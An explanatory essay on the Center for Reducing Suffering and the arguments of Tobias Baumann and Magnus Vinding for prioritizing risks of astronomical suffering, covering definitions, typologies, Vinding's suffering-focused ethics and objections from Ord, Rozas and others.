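# The Center for Reducing Suffering: Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding on prioritizing s-risks

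## The Center for Reducing Suffering and the meaning of "s-risk"

The Center for Reducing Suffering is a small nonprofit think tank that studies how to prevent suffering, especially in the long-term future. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded it in 2020. It focuses mainly on s-risks (suffering risks), which are risks that the future will contain suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything so far. The founders believe that preventing such futures should be among our top priorities. They give equal weight to the suffering of humans, animals, and any artificial minds that can suffer.

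Vinding has a degree in mathematics from the University of Copenhagen and writes mainly on ethics and politics. Baumann worked as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital and did research on cooperative AI at University College London, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page. Their case rests on two books, one by each of them. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), Vinding argues that reducing suffering deserves special priority, and then asks how best to do it. In *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), which is about a hundred pages long, Baumann explains what s-risks are, why one might put them first and how to reduce them. He wrote it mainly for longtermist effective altruists, because no comprehensive introduction to s-risks existed and he thought that community somewhat neglected them.

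Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Many effective altruists accept longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most. Longtermists usually argue that it makes no moral difference when someone lives, and that far more beings will probably live in the future than live now. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, place most of the stakes in futures where humanity or its successors colonize space, since those futures contain most of the expected beings. An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion lives counts as much as a billion certain ones.

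Longtermists have worked mostly on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) and AI safety. Baumann and Vinding saw a gap in this work. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Strategic Plan* describes the suffering-focused perspective as often neglected in such research and deserving of priority in its own right.

### The Center's work, and its larger neighbor

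The Center began with very little money. In its *2020 End-of-Year Fundraiser* (2020), the founders asked for $80,000 and said they had only recently started paying researchers. Five years later, the yearly budget was still around $125,000. Late in 2025, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) announced four new colleagues, bringing the team to seven people, or about five full-time posts, and expected to spend at least $200,000 the next year. All of its funding came from individual donors, according to its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025). By December 2026, the team had shrunk to about three full-time posts, by the Center's own count.

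The Center for Reducing Suffering publishes free books and essays and runs an introductory fellowship on s-risks. In 2026 it added an online course on suffering-focused ethics, moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. That year Vinding also published *Compassionate Purpose*, which combines ethics and self-help for people who work against suffering. Recent posts, listed with the Center's *Essay contest* on space expansion, cover the welfare and rights of AI systems, AI governance and the suffering of wild animals. A working group on s-risks and AI governance is due to start in January 2027, and the Center is trying to raise $100,000 by March to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance.

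The Center for Reducing Suffering most closely resembles the Center on Long-Term Risk, which also exists to prevent s-risks but concentrates on those from AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk is older and much better funded. Its *Fundraiser 2020* (2020) had a target of $550,000, nearly seven times what Baumann and Vinding asked for that winter, and listed conflict and cooperation around transformative AI first among its research areas. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk had two research programs. One studies, through experiments, how AI models take on personality traits, with a growing focus on malevolent ones. The other develops "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every party at least as well off as before, in the hope of preventing catastrophic conflict between them. This work differs somewhat from AI safety in the usual sense, because the center's *Beginner's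 guide to reducing s-risks* treats aligning AI with human intent as neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI.

Baumann and Vinding's Center has kept a wider agenda, which includes ethics and general questions of prioritization as well as s-risks. In its strategic plan, the Center takes no position on how best to influence transformative AI and warns against fixing on one scenario, such as a rapid takeover by a single system. The contrast has narrowed, though, because the planned hires and the new working group make AI governance a central part of its work over the next year.

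### Measuring an s-risk

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor gave an influential definition of "s-risk" in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They apply the term to any possible event that would cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", and they judge significance relative to the expected future suffering that our actions could affect.

Whether an event counts as an s-risk under this definition depends on how much suffering one expects in the future. If someone expects humanity to remain on Earth and treat its animals better and better, a new industry as cruel as factory farming could make up a large part of all future suffering, and would then qualify. If they expect colonies across the galaxy, with misery in some of them, the same industry would account for a negligible share of it. This dependence is sensible for choosing what to work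 on, since the definition covers whatever would dominate the suffering one could still prevent. But nobody can tell whether an event is an s-risk without first estimating how bad the future will be.

Baumann instead compares s-risks with past or present suffering. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) quotes the earlier wording but also defines s-risks as events that would bring about astronomical suffering, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. *Avoiding the Worst* defines them as risks of astronomical total suffering on an unprecedented scale. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) requires several orders of magnitude more than *current* suffering, which is a lower threshold. Animals have probably been suffering for hundreds of millions of years. If earlier ages were about as bad as ours, a world a thousand times worse than today's would have to last for hundreds of thousands of years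 before its suffering exceeded that of the whole past. The difference matters little in practice, because the scenarios that worry Baumann would meet either threshold.

### Why extinction is a different matter

Under any of these definitions, humanity could die out without an s-risk occurring. If a pandemic killed everyone and no other civilization arose, all of humanity's potential would be lost, but nobody would be left to spread suffering beyond Earth. Baumann gives an empty universe as an example of an existential risk that is not an s-risk.

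Althaus and Gloor illustrate the reverse case with a future of 10³⁵ happy individuals, to which some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. There are ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, so humanity has hardly failed to reach its potential. But there are more than a quadrillion times as many unhappy beings as there are humans today, and Althaus and Gloor class the event as an s-risk. Some of the suffering might even be useful to a flourishing civilization. Baumann mentions "suffering subroutines", parts of a useful computation that resemble the processes behind pain in our own brains closely enough to involve suffering.

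An outcome can also be both. An AI system outside human control might wipe out humanity and then fill space with factories, worker robots and simulations, some of them sentient.

How far s-risks and existential risks overlap depends partly on the word "potential". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Someone who thinks a cosmic future has value only if it is free of severe suffering could therefore call every s-risk an existential risk, as Baumann acknowledges. The boundaries of existential risk are also debatable. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves compares four broad approaches to defining the concept and finds that extinction alone does not cover all the cases of interest. Althaus and Gloor object on practical grounds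 to Bostrom's grouping of extinction with vast suffering, because many value systems rank vast suffering as far worse and because work against extinction makes a future more likely but does not reliably make it better.

### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

Baumann sorts s-risks by how they would come about. In an *incidental* s-risk, suffering is a by-product of something that people or machines do for other reasons. His leading examples depend on artificial sentience, the capacity of a digital or other artificial system to have experiences that feel good or bad. If such minds are possible and make good research subjects, and running another one costs almost nothing, then a laboratory that wants reliable results has a reason to run its simulation a billion times. An advanced AI system might do the same to learn about human psychology or to predict what a rival will do. Nobody in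 these cases wants the simulated minds to suffer. Those in charge are indifferent, or would prefer a painless method but will not pay for it. They may not even know that the minds are suffering, since we have no reliable way to detect sentience in systems very different from human brains (Baumann, 2017).

An *agential* s-risk arises when someone intends to cause harm, as a sadistic dictator with advanced technology might. Besides pleasure in cruelty, Baumann includes hatred of an outgroup, vengeance, and threats made in an escalating war to bring about the worst outcome unless the other side yields. A party that carries out such a threat doesn't want suffering for its own sake, but it does intend the suffering, unlike in the laboratory case.

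*Natural* s-risks involve no powerful agent. Baumann's example is wild animals suffering from hunger, disease and predation on a great many planets, as they do on Earth. If humans had put the animals there while making the planets habitable, he would class the result as incidental. He worries least about natural s-risks because no one has observed alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

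Baumann calls his scenarios informed guesses and allows that all of them together may make up only a small fraction of s-risks. He remarks that medieval scholars could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb. The scheme is more reliable than the examples because it is close to exhaustive by construction. It sorts s-risks by whether a powerful agent causes the suffering and, if so, whether the agent intends it. It does not show which kind is most likely, and Baumann leaves that question open.

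### Two objections from Mat Rozas

Mat Rozas reviewed *Avoiding the Worst* in the philosophy journal *Eidos* in 2023. The review is largely admiring, but Rozas finds Baumann's definition too narrow in one respect and too broad in another.

Rozas argues that this definition is too narrow because it leaves out the rise of factory farming. Baumann accepts that consequence. In his typology he denies that animal agriculture is an s-risk that has already happened, because an s-risk has astronomical scope by definition. Factory farming falls short of that scope. Tens of billions of animals live and die in factory farms, but wild animals make up the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth, so industrial farming cannot have multiplied the world's total suffering a thousandfold. Rozas also doubts that anyone can say exactly where a bad future becomes an s-risk, and would rather define s-risks as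 possible futures that may bring about "substantial amounts of suffering".

That amendment would include factory farming, but it would presumably include large wars and famines too, and "substantial" is no more precise than "astronomical". Baumann's case for prioritizing s-risks depends on their being far larger than present-day problems, so with a much lower threshold it would no longer apply to everything called an s-risk. The exclusion of factory farming is a judgment about scale and implies nothing about how much the animals' suffering matters, though some critics see it as a slight to them.

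The objection that the definition is too broad is harder to answer. Rozas imagines a future in which we spread through the universe and everyone's life is amazing, except for a few minutes of very mild discomfort. With 10³⁵ people and five minutes each, the discomfort adds up to roughly 10³⁰ years. Even if a year of torture were as bad as a billion years of mild discomfort, the total would be as bad as 10²¹ years of torture. Under a definition based only on total suffering, this wonderful future counts as a grave s-risk.

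One remedy is to require that the suffering be severe. The Center for Reducing Suffering now does this on its *About us* page, which describes its main priority as avoiding "astronomical amounts of intense suffering". Rozas considers two other remedies: looking at average well-being, or counting net-negative lives, in which the bad outweighs the good. In its plans for 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk combined severity with proportion, writing of futures in which a significant fraction of sentient beings are locked into intense misery. Under all of these proposals, Rozas's happy universe would not be an s-risk, but the proposals give different results for other futures.

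| Future | Total suffering | Total intense suffering | Number of net-negative lives | Share of beings in intense misery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁵ happy lives, each with minutes of mild discomfort | S-risk | Not an s-risk | Not an s-risk | Not an s-risk |
| 10³⁵ happy lives, each with one hour of agony | S-risk | S-risk | Not an s-risk | Not an s-risk |
| 10³⁵ happy lives and 10²⁵ lives of intense misery | S-risk | S-risk | S-risk | Not an s-risk |

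Counting net-negative lives ignores agony in any life that is good overall, even 10³⁵ hours of it. It also requires a rate of exchange between happiness and suffering within a life, which is what suffering-focused ethicists and their critics disagree about. A test of proportion does worse on the last row. Read literally, it excludes a future much like the one Althaus and Gloor used to illustrate an s-risk, because one being in ten billion is not a significant fraction. Average well-being has the same defect, because such a small minority barely changes the average. Rozas concedes that every option has unpalatable implications and cites the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that no way of ranking populations by welfare can satisfy a short list of conditions that each seem hard to give up.

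Of the four, the Center's own wording handles these cases best. It still requires a line between intense suffering and other suffering, and it excludes a future of endless moderate misery, which few people would want to call safe. Unlike the simple total, it also rests on the moral judgment that no quantity of mild discomfort amounts to the kind of catastrophe the Center exists to prevent.

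## Vinding's case for putting extreme suffering first

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) defends two claims. The core claim is that reducing suffering deserves a foremost priority, ahead of making untroubled beings happier. The stronger claim is that we should minimize extreme suffering because nothing else matters as much. He calls suffering extreme when it is so intense that the sufferer finds it unbearable and thinks no good could compensate for it. The stronger claim implies the core claim, but not vice versa. Most of the well-known objections apply only to the stronger claim.

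### A family of views

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, coined the term "suffering-focused ethics". Vinding points out that many of the views it covers leave room for other values. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld combines a strong duty to reduce suffering with respect for autonomy and persons. Clark Wolf, also a philosopher, thinks happiness is good but cannot cancel suffering, as the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* explains. Prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, reach a similar priority without any special theory of suffering.

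Even a classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering symmetrically, can accept the core claim. Vinding, who used to be one, guesses that hardly anyone would accept more than a day of the worst possible suffering for ten years of the greatest possible happiness. Someone who would accept exactly a day gives an hour of that suffering 3,650 times the weight of an hour of that happiness. This ratio comes from a thought experiment and isn't reliable, but a much smaller one would still favor work against suffering in many practical cases.

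Negative utilitarianism is a narrower family of views, which hold that the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering. Toby Ord, a philosopher and prominent effective altruist, wrote *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) to talk friends out of the view. He divides it into four versions. He also imagines a joyful utopia without suffering that is about to lose almost all its happiness, leaving people with only muzak and potatoes for pleasure.

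| Version | How happiness and suffering compare | Should we save the utopia's happiness? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering counts | It makes no difference |
| Lexical | Both count, but no happiness outweighs any suffering | Yes, unless saving it costs a single pinprick |
| Lexical threshold | Both count, but no happiness outweighs suffering beyond a certain amount | Yes, unless saving it costs suffering beyond that amount |
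| Weak | Both count, but suffering counts for more | Yes, if the happiness is great enough to outweigh the cost |

Ord calls the first two versions devastatingly callous. Vinding's stronger claim is closest to the third, so the utopia example doesn't count against his view. He also allows that things other than suffering have value of their own, so he does not call his position utilitarian.

### From the Asymmetry to Omelas

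Vinding's argument begins with the Asymmetry, the view that we have strong reason not to create miserable lives but no strong reason to create happy ones. He illustrates it with a case from Lukas Gloor and Adriano Mannino. You can either fly to an empty planet and fill it with a million happy beings, or fly to a planet where a thousand beings live in misery and give them the means to live happily. Many people would choose to help the thousand.

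That might show only that we favor beings who already exist, so Vinding also considers a second case. He thinks most people would rather see a thousand existing lives turn from happy to miserable than see a million miserable lives added to the world. The suffering of merely possible beings therefore seems to count for much more than their happiness. Gloor and Mannino infer that we care equally about actual and possible suffering. But because the numbers differ a thousandfold, the case shows only that we don't discount possible suffering very steeply, which is enough for Vinding's purpose. He does not need the philosopher David Benatar's more radical view that coming into existence is always a harm.

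But any large future will contain both happy and miserable lives, and the Asymmetry alone does not settle whether the happy ones can make up for the miserable ones. Vinding considers Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city where everyone flourishes except one child, who lives locked in a squalid basement. He asks whether we would create such a city where there had been nothing, and answers that we should not.

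Vinding tests whether the intuition is really about cruelty by holding the act fixed and changing its purpose. Torturing one person to delight a crowd seems plainly wrong, but doing so to spare the crowd from worse torture is at least arguable. The verdict stays the same if the people who would gain know nothing of the victim, which removes sadistic pleasure from the comparison. Pleasure for people who are already well off looks like a poor reason for imposing agony, even when preventing agony might be a good one.

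He also appeals to Derek Parfit's "compensation principle", that benefits to one person who is already well off cannot compensate for another person's burdens. Parfit called this clearly true, except when the burdened person loves the one who benefits. Yet Parfit later wrote that other people's good lives could compensate for some bad lives, and Vinding complains in a footnote that Parfit never reconciled the two claims. They may be easier to reconcile than Vinding allows. The child in Omelas clearly gets nothing back from the citizens' happiness, but someone can grant that and still think that enough happiness would make the city better than an empty plain. Taken as a ban on every such exchange, the principle would also rule out a music festival that gives one neighbor a miserable night. Vinding comes close to accepting that in theory, and adds that in practice happiness nearly always prevents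 some suffering too.

Vinding needs a further step to get from not building Omelas to putting the prevention of such suffering first. Few of us would accept a hundred dollars if it meant that a stranger would be tortured for an hour. Declining to give a hundred dollars to stop that torture feels quite different, but the possible outcomes are practically identical, and Vinding attributes the difference in feeling largely to bias. Anyone who believes in a deep moral difference between doing harm and allowing it can agree with him about Omelas but reject this further step.

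### The principle of sympathy for intense suffering

We usually let people judge their own trade-offs. If a runner says that finishing the marathon was worth the pain, we take her word for it. Vinding accepts this rule for most of life, but it fails when people's judgments conflict. Someone in agony may judge that no good could outweigh it, while someone in bliss may judge that the bliss outweighs even the worst agony.

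His solution is the "principle of sympathy for intense suffering", by which we should side with the sufferer. It applies when the sufferer finds the experience unbearable, meaning they cannot consent to it even when trying their hardest, and also judges, if only for a moment, that no positive good could outweigh it. Vinding holds that we should minimize such moments before we do anything else. For beings that cannot make these judgments, presumably including most animals, suffering of comparable intensity counts in the same way.

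Vinding prefers the sufferer's verdict partly out of sympathy for whoever is worst off. If the blissful person's verdict prevailed, fortunate people would be deciding that other people's agony was worth it. He also doubts that anyone has experienced bliss great enough to support that verdict, whereas people certainly have reached the opposite one, and some have stood by it afterwards.

In 1973, a gas explosion severely burned Dax Cowart, who was 25, and doctors treated him for fourteen months although he repeatedly asked them to let him die. He went on to earn a law degree, marry and live what he called a happy life. He still wished he had died rather than undergo the treatment, and he held that no happiness could make up for it. Depression or a lack of later joys cannot easily explain this judgment. Anyone who rejects Vinding's principle has to say either that Cowart was wrong about his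 own life or that the rest of us need not accept his judgment when we weigh his suffering against other people's good.

But the principle also covers many people unlike Cowart. Suppose someone passing a kidney stone sincerely judges that nothing could be worth the pain, but a week later is very glad to be alive and thinks that being alive was easily worth it. Both conditions were met for a moment, so under the principle the judgment made during the pain is decisive, and the later one doesn't count against it. Cowart's case doesn't support this, because he never changed his mind.

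Vinding responds to a version of this worry that the researcher Katja Grace raised in 2012. Grace pointed out that people eating potato chips also disregard everything else in the moment, yet nobody concludes that chips are supremely important. Vinding replies that the craving for chips does not survive reflection, whereas concern about suffering does. In a Future of Life Institute survey with more than 14,000 respondents, "minimizing suffering" was the most popular aim for a future civilization, and presumably most respondents were comfortable when they answered. He adds that we remember bad experiences as milder than they were. These replies make it likely that comfortable people underrate suffering, but they do not establish that a person in agony can compare it well with every possible good, since most goods are hard to keep in mind at such a time.

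In a separate chapter, Vinding tries to ground the priority in moral fact. His first premise is that extreme suffering is inherently bad, and that anyone undergoing it directly perceives that it ought not to occur. Our future selves, like other beings, are distinct from our present experience, so he sees no good reason to heed this "ought" in our own case and ignore it in others'. His second premise is that this "ought" has more force than anything else. He concedes that only direct experience could finally confirm either premise and that his arguments may do little to convince a skeptic. The second premise is weaker because it makes a comparison, and experiencing one side of a comparison, however vividly, does not reveal the other. One can adopt the principle of sympathy without accepting this chapter's argument or believing in moral facts.

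### Where does the line fall?

If unendurable suffering outranks everything else, then a split second of it is worse than any length of suffering that stays just bearable. Vinding accepts this in theory. But he says that in practice, long and intense suffering will almost certainly become unbearable at some point, and outsiders can rarely tell when, so we should try to prevent both kinds.

He also questions the intuition that a second cannot matter so much. If every duration is multiplied by a billion, the second becomes more than thirty years of the worst agony, compared with a vastly longer stretch of mild headaches, and many people's sympathies shift. If the value of an experience is proportional to its length, both comparisons should have the same answer, so one of our reactions must be mistaken, though the exercise does not show which. Mayerfeld would require a minimum duration as well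 as a minimum intensity, which avoids the split-second case but adds a second threshold to set.

Ord doubts that there can be any such line. His argument uses a finite series of levels of suffering, from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each level is only finitely many times as bad as the one below it, then multiplying those factors together makes agony only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. Some amount of happiness, perhaps one happy year, outweighs a pinprick, so enough happiness must outweigh agony, even the agony of a million people. The main way to avoid this conclusion is to hold that somewhere in the series a barely noticeable increase makes suffering infinitely worse.

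Vinding sees a natural place for such a break at the point where consent becomes impossible. He compares it to a spring that pulls harder the further we stretch it, until one more tiny stretch snaps it. Alternatively, he suggests, the boundary may be vague, as with baldness, where no single hair makes the difference. He adds that Ord's side also has an awkward implication, that enough mild headaches would be worse than a full day of the worst torture. The spring is a good analogy for how a small change in a stimulus might produce a large change in feeling, but Ord's steps are steps in the feeling itself, so Vinding has to deny that a smooth series of feelings exists. He supports this with analogies from physics and a speculative theory of brain waves, but no measurements of pain.

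A break of this kind is at least logically coherent. Each outcome can be described by a pair (S, H), where S is the number of moments of unendurable suffering and H is the balance of everything else. Outcome 1 is better than outcome 2 if S₁ < S₂, or if S₁ = S₂ and H₁ > H₂. This rule ranks all outcomes consistently, but it violates the "continuity" axiom of standard decision theory, which implies that a small enough risk of the worst outcome can be worth taking for the sake of something better.

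Without continuity, even the tiniest reduction in the probability of extreme suffering takes precedence over any guaranteed joy. Someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream should first ask which flavor leads to less extreme suffering in expectation, and consider taste only if the two tie. Vinding suggests in a footnote that people may round very small probabilities down to zero, which would solve this problem but requires another cutoff.

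A defender might try to make the break less abrupt by supposing that the happiness needed for compensation grows without limit as suffering approaches the line. Effective altruists debated this proposal in 2025. Under it, a happy enough population can outweigh suffering just short of the line. But if that suffering gets very slightly worse and crosses the line, the defender must say that things have become worse overall, however much everyone else's life improves at the same time. This case made at least one advocate of the threshold less confident.

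Little of Vinding's practical program depends on this dispute. As he points out, a classical utilitarian who gave extreme suffering a large enough finite weight would set much the same priorities today, although on that view a vast enough happy population could outweigh the suffering.

### Trade-offs within a life

Ord considers another objection the most important, and applies it to all four versions of negative utilitarianism. People constantly accept some suffering for the sake of happiness, such as when they train at the gym or sprint for a bus to reach the theater on time. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, measured by how much each contributes to a person's well-being. This trade would make everyone better off, but if suffering counts ten times as much morally, its moral value is 10 − 50 = −40, and we should prevent it. Ord argues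 that a theory that makes everyone worse off by their own judgment cannot be based on concern for them.

Much of this objection doesn't apply to Vinding's view, because the pain people accept at the gym isn't unendurable. He also notes that we often bear discomfort to avoid worse discomfort later. The objection applies only where people would willingly accept unendurable suffering for a great reward. Here he can reply that the agreement is not really unanimous, because a person who consents beforehand cannot consent during the suffering. Vinding asks how we could justify imposing such an experience on an unwilling moment of consciousness, whether or not we call it "us".

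This is consistent, but it means that a person's rejection of their suffering at any one moment outweighs the rest of their life. Most people think an adult may choose a terrible ordeal for the sake of decades they will value, and may reasonably be glad of it later. Vinding lets readers restrict the principle to trade-offs between persons, where he considers it most relevant. That version is easier to defend, and it still implies that Omelas is wrong.

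Ord also claimed that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Simon Knutsson (2016) objects that Ord's essay makes strong claims without adequate caveats or references to work that challenges them. Vinding quotes a list by Knutsson that includes Wolf, Thomas Metzinger and Joseph Mendola, as well as Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who described themselves as members of "the negative utilitarian family". Ord's claim was too sweeping, although several of the people listed hold only similar views, and Arrhenius and Bykvist have endorsed a leading argument against the theory. Vinding later wrote a full reply, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, in which he also accuses Ord of misrepresenting Karl Popper, whose remarks on suffering inspired the theory.

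### Would it be right to destroy the world?

The philosopher R. N. Smart, who gave negative utilitarianism its name, argued in 1958 that its followers should support destroying the world, because the suffering involved would be small compared with all the suffering that would otherwise follow. Ord repeats the argument and applies it to individual deaths. If a typical life contains more bad than good, then under negative utilitarianism murder greatly benefits the victim and is regrettable only because other people react badly to it.

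Vinding accepts much of this in theory. On his principle, it would have been better had the world never existed, and he blames the world for that, not the principle. It would also be right to press a button that painlessly ended all sentient life if the only alternative were for life to continue with the extreme suffering it contains. A button that removed the extreme suffering and spared everyone could be better still. On individual deaths, he points to the grief of the bereaved and the loss of someone who could have reduced suffering. Both are effects on others, however, and he concedes in a footnote that, considered only from a person's own perspective, staying alive is bad because it carries a risk of extreme suffering.

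In practice, Vinding emphatically rejects any attempt to end life, because it would probably fail and leave behind a less stable and less compassionate civilization. If humanity did disappear, another species or a civilization from elsewhere might take its place and cause more suffering than we would. An empty future and a decent one also differ much less in suffering than a decent future and a terrible one, so people who want to reduce suffering gain more by cooperating with others to prevent the worst outcomes.

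Knutsson, whom Vinding cites, adds that classical utilitarians have a similar problem, because their theory implies that we should kill everyone and replace them with happier beings if doing so would produce a greater sum of happiness. This is a fair reply to Ord, who is sympathetic to utilitarianism, but it will not persuade anyone who rejects both theories for the same reason.

Such a critic wants destroying the world to be wrong in itself, and some suffering-focused views imply that it is. In his defense, Vinding cites Mayerfeld, who is sure that seeking to destroy sentient life would be wrong even if it were painless, and Wolf, who appeals to an obligation not to kill. Anyone who holds only the core claim can give the same answer, since a foremost priority is compatible with a ban on killing, but someone who holds that extreme suffering outweighs everything else would have to drop the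 ban whenever killing prevented enough of it. Vinding recommends such a ban even on purely suffering-minimizing views, but on those views the reason to keep it is the expected consequences of breaking it.

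## Why artificial and astronomical suffering rank high

Someone can accept everything Vinding claims about extreme suffering and still spend a career on palliative care or the welfare of farmed chickens. Prioritizing s-risks instead requires further beliefs about how large the future will be and how much we can influence it.

### The astronomical atrocity problem

In what he calls the "astronomical atrocity problem", Vinding asks whether extremely happy lives for 10³² people could justify lives full of extreme suffering for another 10²⁴. Only about one person in a hundred million would be suffering, a ratio that Brian Tomasik considers wildly optimistic for a future in space. Yet the victims would outnumber everyone alive today by more than a hundred trillion to one.

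Vinding points out that, on some fairly common views, happiness can outweigh suffering at a small scale but fail to outweigh it when both are scaled up. A classical utilitarian would instead say that if the happiness of a hundred million people outweighs the misery of one, it still does when we multiply both by 10²⁴.

On one such view, happiness has diminishing returns but suffering does not. Suppose, for illustration, that *N* happy lives have a value of *N*^¾, so that doubling their number raises it by about 68%, and that each miserable life subtracts 1,000. A planet with 10¹⁰ happy people and 100 miserable ones scores about 32 million minus 100,000, which is clearly good. In Vinding's future, the proportion of victims is the same, but the score is 10²⁴ minus 10²⁷, so suffering outweighs happiness a thousand to one. Preventing suffering could therefore deserve supreme priority on a cosmic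 scale even if it did not on Earth.

The lexical threshold view from Ord's list can lead to the same verdict. In Vinding's example, the threshold is the intense, lifelong suffering of 10²⁰ beings, and his imagined future contains ten thousand times as many victims. Diminishing returns can also produce a threshold, because if the value of happiness levels off toward a ceiling, no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering whose badness exceeds that ceiling. Vinding doesn't need either argument, because under his principle of sympathy for intense suffering, no amount of happiness could justify even one life of such suffering.

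Both devices have awkward consequences. In the numerical example, each of 10²² separate planets is good on its own, but all of them together are a catastrophe, even if nobody on one planet ever learns of the others. It is hard to see why happiness here should be worth less because strangers in another galaxy are happy. The result also depends on applying diminishing returns to happiness but not to suffering. If they applied equally to both, happiness would outweigh suffering by a thousand to one. Readers who reject this asymmetry can still agree with Vinding about the worst cases, since in some possible futures suffering would outweigh happiness on any measure.

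### Three premises and three futures

The atrocity problem concerns how we should judge a future, but leaves open what to do about it. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) bases the practical case for focusing on s-risks on three premises: longtermism; a "suffering focus", which puts averting severe suffering ahead of other long-term goals; and worst-case focus, the claim that preventing the worst outcomes is the best way to reduce expected future suffering. He later gave each premise a chapter in *Avoiding the Worst*.

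The main difficulty with longtermism is that later generations can undo most of what we do now, and they may be better placed to solve their own problems. Baumann replies that by then society may already be on a course it cannot leave, and that people who could prevent s-risks may not care enough to try. Later generations' better knowledge would also come partly from earlier research. Even someone who sees no good opportunities today could invest money for people who find some later. As a compromise, Baumann proposes trying to improve the state of civilization one or two centuries from now, in the hope that this improves the very long run.

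The suffering focus is partly a moral claim and partly a prediction. Many moral views would prioritize reducing suffering if a vast moral catastrophe is likely, but only strongly suffering-focused views would do so if the future will contain little suffering. Optimists point out that technology makes it easier to get what we want without causing suffering, that few people wish to do harm, and that the world has improved on many measures. Baumann considers this weak evidence about a distant future, and weaker still once we count animals. He also notes that accepting the Asymmetry and longtermism could be enough to support the suffering focus, without a more extreme ethical theory.

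Baumann explains worst-case focus by comparing three futures. In the first, better technology and morals have ended severe suffering. In the second, there is about as much suffering as now, because factory farms or their equivalents persist and nobody does enough about wild animal suffering. In the third, an s-risk occurs. If these futures contain 0, 1 and 1,000,000 units of suffering, moving one percentage point of probability from the second to the first prevents 0.01 units in expectation. Moving a thousandth of a percentage point from the third to the second prevents about 10 units, a thousand times as much.

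Baumann suspects that our intuitions miss this. Reducing suffering from 10 units to 0 feels better than reducing it from 100 to 90, although both prevent the same amount. Vinding uses a similar argument against making the abolition of suffering on Earth our main goal. But the ranking in the example also depends on tractability, and it would reverse if we could shift the probability of the middling future by a percentage point and that of the worst one by only a billionth of a point. Baumann acknowledges that s-risks may be far harder to reduce than suffering on a smaller scale.

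### How likely is an s-risk?

Baumann (2017) argued that the probability of s-risks is not negligible. They could arise in many unrelated ways, including some that nobody has thought of, so the chance of at least one may be considerable even if each is improbable. For example, ten independent routes, each with a probability of one in ten thousand, have a combined probability of about one in a thousand. Althaus and Gloor add that people tend to underestimate such combined probabilities.

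The routes are less independent than this suggests. Vinding writes that astronomical suffering roughly requires two things: large-scale space colonization and too little concern for suffering. If either were missing, most of the routes would close at once. He and Baumann find both conditions plausible. Baumann sees no reason to expect technological progress to stop soon, barring a global disaster, and thinks even a civilization confined to Earth could contain vast numbers of sentient beings. Vinding mentions projects to settle Mars and humanity's present treatment of animals. He also cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who expects expansion into space to bring perpetual conflict and insecurity, though Vinding does not treat that analysis as certain.

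Factory farming is their main precedent. Hardly anyone wanted animals to suffer, but people wanted cheap meat, producers found an efficient way to supply it, and most of us were indifferent enough to let it happen. Baumann thinks technological capacity and indifference were enough to cause this suffering, and he expects the same combination to be dangerous when the technology is more powerful. The precedent is also evidence against the hope that ordinary human kindness will prevent disasters, because factory farming spread even though most people disapprove of cruelty to animals.

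One precedent can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often it operates. Baumann acknowledges that cultured meat might make factory farming obsolete within a century. He also mentions an argument that technology has so far reduced animal suffering overall, because civilization destroyed habitats in which wild animals would have suffered. He regards this effect as incidental and therefore uninformative about future technology. That is reasonable, but it means the historical record supports a claim about human indifference better than a claim about the total amount of suffering.

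### Artificial minds

The conditions of factory farming could recur on a much larger scale with artificial minds, because they would be useful, cheap to copy and easy to ignore. They might have no face or voice that we would respond to, and Baumann points out that philosophers and scientists failed to recognize sentience in animals for thousands of years.

All this assumes that artificial sentience is possible. Baumann imagines surgeons replacing the neurons of a sentient brain, one at a time, with chips that do the same job. It seems odd that sentience would vanish at any particular replacement. Someone who thinks biology matters can answer that it would fade gradually, so the thought experiment is suggestive at best. Baumann adds that several leading theories of consciousness allow for artificial sentience in principle. But one of them, integrated information theory, ties consciousness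 to a machine's physical structure, so it gives little support to the idea of sentient software on ordinary computers.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were 90% that such systems are possible in principle, 65% that someone will create them by 2100 and 20% that someone will do so by 2030. Many respondents also expected digital minds' collective capacity for welfare to grow rapidly after the first ones are created.

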